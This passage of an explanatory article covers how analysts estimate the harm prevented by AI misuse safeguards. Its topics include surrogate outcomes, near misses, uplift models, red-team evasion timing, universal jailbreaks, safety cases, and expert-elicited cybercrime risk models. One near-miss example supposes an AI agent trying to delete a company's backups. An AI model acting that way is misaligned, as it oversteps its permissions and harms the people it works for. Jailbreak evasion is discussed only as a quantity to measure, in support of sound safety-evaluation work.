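The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, patients in the drug and placebo groups had rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart at similar rates, but these were more often fatal with the drugs. Researchers also stopped a follow-up trial of another drug because more patients died. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?*, trials like CAST are valuable because they measure outcomes such as death instead of stand-ins for them.

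An outcome can predict a harm without being a valid stand-in for a measure's effect on it. Reducing the stand-in must itself reduce the harm, and the measure must not increase the harm in some way that the stand-in misses:

effect on harm = effect through the stand-in + effect through every other path

In CAST, the drugs' other effects were harmful and outweighed any benefit from suppressing extra heartbeats. The trial doesn't show whether suppressing them helped. A stand-in can still be useful when a treatment also affects the outcome in other ways, but researchers then have to measure those other effects or show that they are small.

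An AI safeguard could fail in the same way. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model and 10% succeed. A new filter lowers the success rate to 2%, and the developer trusts it enough to drop identity checks. If 600 people then try to misuse the model, 12 succeed instead of 10, so harm rises by 20% even though the filter cut the success rate by 80%.

Researchers can check a stand-in where the harm is common enough to count. For example, they could compare many safeguards against fraud and see whether those that reduced attack success the most also reduced fraud the most. Applying the result to biological weapons would still require assuming that the two harms depend on attack success in the same way. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied CAST's findings to many kinds of heart disease that the trial did not study. Similarly, the failure of one stand-in does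 not show that the others are unreliable.

### What near misses add

A near miss is an event in which most of the steps towards a harm occurred but the last one did not. For instance, an AI agent might try to delete a company's backups and fail only because it lacked permission. Near misses are a proxy for the harm that involves most of the same steps, so their link to it is easier to defend than that of a score on an artificial test.

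If every disaster starts as an event of this kind, then:

expected disasters = number of such events × chance that one becomes a disaster

Suppose there are 50 near misses a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster. We would then expect a disaster about once in 20 years. If near misses are independent, a year with only 25 is roughly 2,100 times as likely if a measure halves their rate as if it has no effect. A year without a disaster is only about 1.03 times as likely. Counting near misses for one year can therefore provide as much evidence as counting disasters for centuries.

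But the evidence is about near misses, and it applies to disasters only if the chance that an event becomes a disaster stays the same. Suppose 25 of the 50 events involve careless users and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster. The other 25 involve skilled attackers, and each has a 19 in 10,000 chance. The expected number of disasters is the same as before. A measure that stops only the careless users halves the number of events but lowers the expected number of disasters by just 5%.

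Some measures also increase the number of near misses when they work. If ten dangerous actions a year used to cause harm and a new permission check stops nine, the developer will record nine near misses a year instead of none. Analysts should count all the dangerous actions, including those that caused harm, and record separately how many the check stopped. They also need to keep detection constant, as with any count of incidents.

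Even an excellent record of an AI system's behaviour may not reveal what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an invented medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned their effects. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two internal models of the disease fit all the AI's observed behaviour, but they lead to opposite choices of treatment for these patients.

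The record still narrows the possibilities. The AI's internal estimate of the second treatment's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. In other examples, the whole range lies on one side of zero, so observers can rule out a choice. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when this is possible for an AI that maximises its expected score and has learned the true effects of its actions in the original setting. Observers are more likely to be able to rule out a choice when the new conditions were common in the original data, but developers usually have the least data about the extreme conditions in which they most fear a disaster.

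## How is the amount of harm prevented estimated?

When a harm is too rare to count, analysts can break it into parts that are easier to estimate, such as how many people attempt it each year and how often they succeed. Multiplying the parts gives the expected damage, with or without a safeguard. Tests can supply some of these estimates, but others are experts' guesses.

### The uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the harm that safeguards prevent when an AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts an attempt only if the person works on it for more than two weeks.

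The calculation needs four inputs:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that people are willing to spend on an attempt
- p(t), the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds

The risk is then:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success. It weights the chance for each amount of time by the share of people who spend that long. Clymer and colleagues use three versions of the success curve p(t): one for a world without the assistant, one for the unprotected assistant and one for the protected assistant. The other inputs stay the same. Two differences follow:

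added risk = risk with the protected assistant − risk without the assistant

harm prevented = risk with the unprotected assistant − risk with the protected assistant

The paper's printed formula for the risk without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. By the paper's definitions, it should use the no-assistant curve, as the calculations below do. With the printed formula, any safeguard that slowed attackers down would seem to make the world safer than if the assistant did not exist.

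### How lost time lowers the chance of success

Experts estimate the no-assistant curve from their knowledge of the threat, and the unprotected curve with the help of capability tests. For the protected curve, the developer records how long a red team spends evading the safeguards to get answers to a list of harmful requests. Suppose a novice makes Q requests per day with the unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes a total time of E(r). Then:

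p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

If evading safeguards adds two months to two months of work, someone who spends four months with the protected assistant has the same chance of success as someone who spends two months with the unprotected one.

Account bans need separate treatment because a red team that keeps losing its accounts finds fewer attacks. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling red-team members when the developer would have banned them, letting them continue, and adding a time penalty. A second team tries to get around the identity checks to measure how large that penalty should be.

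In an invented example, there are ten attempts a year and each success causes 1,000 units of damage. With the unprotected assistant, the chance of success is zero for the first half-month and then rises by 2 percentage points a month. Evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself.

| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it unprotected | Success with it protected |
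|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 20% | 2% | 7% | 3% |
| 10 months | 10% | 6% | 19% | 9% |
| Average | | 1% | 4% | 1.5% |

The expected damage without the assistant is 10 × 1,000 × 1%, or 100 units a year. It is 400 units with the unprotected assistant and 150 with the protected one, so the safeguards prevent 250 units a year. That is 83% of the 300 units the unprotected assistant would add, but only 62.5% of the total 400, because the safeguards can't prevent the 100 units of damage that would occur without the assistant.

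The people who spend ten months make only a tenth of the attempts, but they account for 60% of the residual risk. A safeguard that works by wasting people's time is most effective against those who have little time.

The formula gives unrealistic results when safeguards are very strong. If evading them took three times as long as the work, the average chance of success would be 0.6%, which is lower than the chance without an assistant. A sensible attacker would stop using the assistant long before that.

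### Which inputs matter most?

A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see how much the result moves. The simplest kind changes one input at a time:

| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Share of added risk removed | Share of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 83% | 62.5% |
| 20 attempts instead of 10 | 500 | 83% | 62.5% |
| 0.1% succeed without the assistant instead of 1% | 250 | 64% | 62.5% |
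| 2% succeed with it unprotected instead of 4% | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 3% succeed with it protected instead of 1.5% | 100 | 33% | 25% |

The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of both percentages. A developer can therefore defend a claim such as "our safeguards remove 83% of the added risk" without knowing how many people want to cause the harm. But the amount of harm prevented is proportional to the number of attempts and the damage per success, which are often the hardest numbers to estimate.

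Changing one input at a time can mislead when inputs depend on each other. If only 2% of people succeeded with the unprotected assistant, fewer would succeed with the protected one too, because the model calculates the protected curve from the unprotected one. If the protected rate fell to 1.2%, the safeguards would prevent 80 units instead of 50.

### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

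A capable assistant may tempt people who would otherwise never have tried to cause harm, but this estimate assumes a fixed number of attempts. Suppose there would be 10 attempts a year without the assistant and 20 with the protected version. The risk with the protected version is then 20 × 1,000 × 1.5%, or 300 units, and the added risk is 200 units instead of 50. Using 20 attempts in both cases gives an added risk of only 100 units, because it overstates the risk without the assistant. A conservative estimate therefore uses a high number of attempts with the assistant and a low number without it.

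The estimate can also be too low if it ignores attempts that the safeguards deter. If the unprotected assistant would have attracted 20 attempts and the safeguards deter half of them, the risk falls from 800 units to 150, so the safeguards prevent 650 units instead of 250.

The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. But an assistant might help someone plan a more destructive attack, which would raise D, or give people a method they could never have found alone. The safeguards in the example safety case include reporting users to the police, which can stop an attacker who still has months to spare. The model also leaves out attackers who switch to other AI systems. Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so an analyst can't assume that it is too high.

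Assuming that attempts are independent does not change the expected damage, as long as the average success rate is right, but it does change how the damage is spread over time. Ten independent attempts with a 1.5% chance each give a 14% chance of at least one success in a year. If a shared jailbreak makes all ten succeed or fail together, there is a 1.5% chance of ten successes at once. The expected damage is 150 units in both cases, but a government that could cope with one attack might not cope with ten.

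The model also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they make a fixed number each day. A real attacker could skip the questions that the safeguards block most reliably and look up the answers in a textbook, which would take less time than the model predicts. Clymer and colleagues partly compensate by letting the red team choose the easiest requests first. They also recommend setting the daily number of requests at an upper limit.

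Finally, the model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. This may be reasonable for a complicated biological weapon, but not for a harm that takes only a few requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify for such harms.

### If the safeguards suddenly fail

The estimate describes safeguards as they performed in tests, but someone may publish a universal jailbreak after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with a program that starts attempts to cause harm at random times, makes the safeguards useless on a chosen day, and calculates how the risk changes as people continue their attempts. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable limit.

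The delay arises because attempts take time. In the example above, someone who has spent four months with the protected assistant has a 3% chance of success, a chance they would have reached in two months with the unprotected assistant. If the safeguards fail at that point, another month's work raises the chance to 5%, instead of the 4% it would have reached if the safeguards had held.

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that fixes a jailbreak, or restricts access, within one month of noticing it. They chose one month arbitrarily, but it fits within the three simulated months and leaves the developer about two months to notice the jailbreak. This is one reason they want red teams to keep testing after release and to look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as attackers would.

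The three-month figure depends on the chosen inputs and on the assumption that the jailbreak does not lead to more attempts. That assumption is doubtful, since a widely reported jailbreak could attract people who had not planned to attack anyone. If the number of attempts rose sharply, the risk could pass the limit sooner.

### From an estimate to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a limit in a particular setting. The example from Clymer and colleagues starts with the claim that the assistant does not increase a certain kind of risk by more than a threshold. It then divides this into smaller claims:

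- The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one identified route.
- The tests and the uplift model do not understate the risk on that route, including the risk over the next month if the safeguards fail.
- The estimated risk is below the threshold, and the developer will respond within a month if it is about to exceed it.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place for as long as it offers the assistant.

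The developer compares the uplift model's estimate of added risk with the threshold. If the threshold were 100 units, the protected assistant in the example would pass with 50, and the unprotected one would fail with 300.

This format makes gaps in the argument easier to find. For example, the claim that the red team is at least as capable as real attackers needs its own evidence. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them well for success, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. But for several important claims, including that the uplift model's inputs are conservative, the only evidence listed is expert assessment, and the format doesn't make those assessments more accurate.

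Murray and colleagues also point out that a developer has to be extremely confident in every supporting claim to be confident in the main one. If a case depends on ten independent claims, a developer that is 95% sure of each should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true.

### Network models of cybercrime

In December 2025, a group led by the non-profit SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. These models are more detailed than the uplift model because they include AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often they attack and the damage they do, as well as on their chance of success.

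Each model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. At the top is the hardest task that an AI system can solve in a test of hacking skill. This influences the chance that an attacker completes each step of the attack, such as getting into a network or stealing a password. Every step has to succeed, so with B for the AI's test result, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

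P(success) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B) × …

Each factor is the chance that an attacker completes a step given that they completed the one before, so the steps don't have to be independent.

The team collected baseline figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press. Most of the data came from before criminals widely used AI. The data are sparse because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often keep quiet. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted the expert's corrections.

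No data link a score on a hacking test to the success of real attacks, so the team asked experts to estimate the connection. It approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For each quantity, they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. This took so much work that the experts covered only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts.

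The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input from an expert's range, calculates the total damage, and repeats this many times. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, so it never combines one expert's optimistic estimate of the number of attackers with another's pessimistic estimate of their skill. The result is a range of possible annual losses.

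### What the cybercrime models found

AI with October 2025 capabilities raised expected losses in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. An AI system that could solve every task in the tests raised them further. The main cause of the increases varied across the models. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging.

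In the other two models, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the expected losses. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would get in the attackers' way. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the team calculated the mean from the lowest value, the most likely value and the highest value:

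mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline range runs from 0 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, so its mean is about 23. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10. Expected damage falls by more than half, even though the most likely value stays the same.

The team could compare the human and simulated experts on the ransomware model for small businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack were all 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total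 losses, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight models may therefore be too low, though nobody knows whether the human experts were right.

The team also ran a sensitivity analysis, varying all the inputs together, to measure how much the range of total losses would change if someone knew one factor exactly. All four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty.

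These models can't yet estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. The paper suggests multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets such access. That factor should apply only to the added risk, since attackers who fail to get access can still use their old methods:

risk = baseline risk + probability of access × added risk with full access

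In the worked example above, the baseline is 100 units and the unprotected assistant adds 300. A one in six chance of access to it gives a total risk of 150, the same as the uplift model's result for the protected assistant.

### How accurate are the experts?

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice wrong numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities for the steps of a ransomware attack, after replacing three of them, and the reasoning behind them, with false versions:

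| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

In all three cases, the expert's view was closer to the original number. Murray and colleagues conclude that their process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. That conclusion is too strong for a test of one expert and three numbers, especially since he had been warned that some values might be false. To know whether he could tell good estimates from bad ones, we would also need to know how many of the nine genuine values he disputed. The test also doesn't show that the original estimates were correct, and Murray and colleagues describe the data behind all three as weak.

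A better test is to compare experts' forecasts with what later happens, as the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory made possible. The results are from Hong and colleagues:

| Completed the core tasks | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The forecast for the internet group was almost twice the actual rate, which could be due to chance. If the true rate were the forecast 12%, five or fewer of the 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. The error for the AI group is too large to plausibly be due to chance, because the forecast 27% rate would have meant about 21 successes instead of four.

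The median forecasts imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. That ratio is within the trial's confidence interval, so the forecasters could have been right about it, but they were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with AI.

In an uplift model with ten attempts, each causing 1,000 units of damage if it succeeds, the forecasts imply that AI adds 1,500 units of expected damage, while the observed rates imply that it reduces expected damage by 140. The trial is a good reason to treat an expert's best guess about an untested capability as highly uncertain. But one trial does not show that experts generally exaggerate the effect of AI, and they might underestimate it for other tasks or newer models.

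### Are the numbers too precise?

An estimate that combines dozens of guesses can be mistaken for a measurement. Readers may repeat "the safeguards prevent 250 units a year" without the range around it, or without knowing that the number of attempts was a guess. A developer could also adjust a few uncertain inputs until the estimated risk fell below its threshold.

The SaferAI team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. It publishes them so that experts can identify exactly where they disagree. If one expert says that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware and another says it won't, they may just be using the word differently. If one expects damage to double and the other expects a tenfold increase, they can trace their disagreement to particular steps in the estimate. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can turn out to be wrong. For example, if a model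 predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay the same, the model needs revising.

This is a good reason to publish the estimates, but the prediction may be hard to check. AI systems, criminals' methods and companies' defences all change at once, so losses might rise for reasons that have little to do with AI. Murray and colleagues recognise this and hope to record predictions before new uplift trials, which would be a clearer test.

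The team also considers its results useful for comparing risks and seeing whether they are rising or falling. That is plausible for large differences, but the apparent fall in two models shows that even the direction can depend on how the experts express uncertainty. Murray and colleagues go further and say that their methods make high confidence in overall claims possible, but the evidence so far doesn't support that.

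Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than no model. They also warn that too much caution can amount to "crying wolf". If an analyst, to be safe, doubles the number of attempts, the damage per success and the increase in the chance of success, the estimated added risk becomes eight times as large, rising from 50 units to 400 in the worked example. Stating a range for each input keeps these safety margins from being hidden in a single number.

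### Making a decision with a range

To decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile, a developer needs to know whether the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks, which include extra computing and the lost value of legitimate requests it refuses. This doesn't always require a precise estimate of the harm prevented.

In the worked example, the safeguards prevent 25 units of damage per attempt. Suppose the developer is unsure whether there are 4, 10 or 30 attempts a year. The safeguards then prevent 100, 250 or 750 units a year. The uncertainty affects the decision only if they cost the equivalent of between 100 and 750 units a year, because at a lower cost they are worthwhile in all three cases and at a higher cost in none.

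If the safeguards cost 200 units, they are worthwhile if there are more than eight attempts a year. Experts can more easily judge whether there will be more than eight attempts than estimate the exact number. If the three possibilities are equally likely, the safeguards prevent about 367 units of damage on average, so a developer that goes by expected damage should use them.

The same figures can be used to estimate how much to spend on finding out the true number of attempts. Knowing it would change the decision only if the number were 4, in which case dropping the safeguards would save 100 units. The chance of that is one in three, so a study to find the number is worth at most about 33 units for this decision alone.

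The developer should also compare the safeguards with cheaper ones. Suppose a simpler filter costs 40 units and prevents 80% as much harm. The full system costs 160 units more, but it prevents only 50 more units of harm with ten attempts and 150 more with 30. The simpler filter is therefore the better choice on these figures.

For catastrophic harms, a regulator may also set a limit on the added risk. The full system leaves 5 units of added risk per attempt, for a total of 20, 50 or 150 units in the three cases. If the limit is 100 units, only the highest case exceeds it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that decision-makers may want to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, as well as the expected harm. If the three cases are equally likely, the added risk has a one in three chance of exceeding the limit. A regulator that tolerates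 only a 5% chance would require stronger safeguards or tighter limits on access, even though the existing safeguards prevent more harm than they cost.
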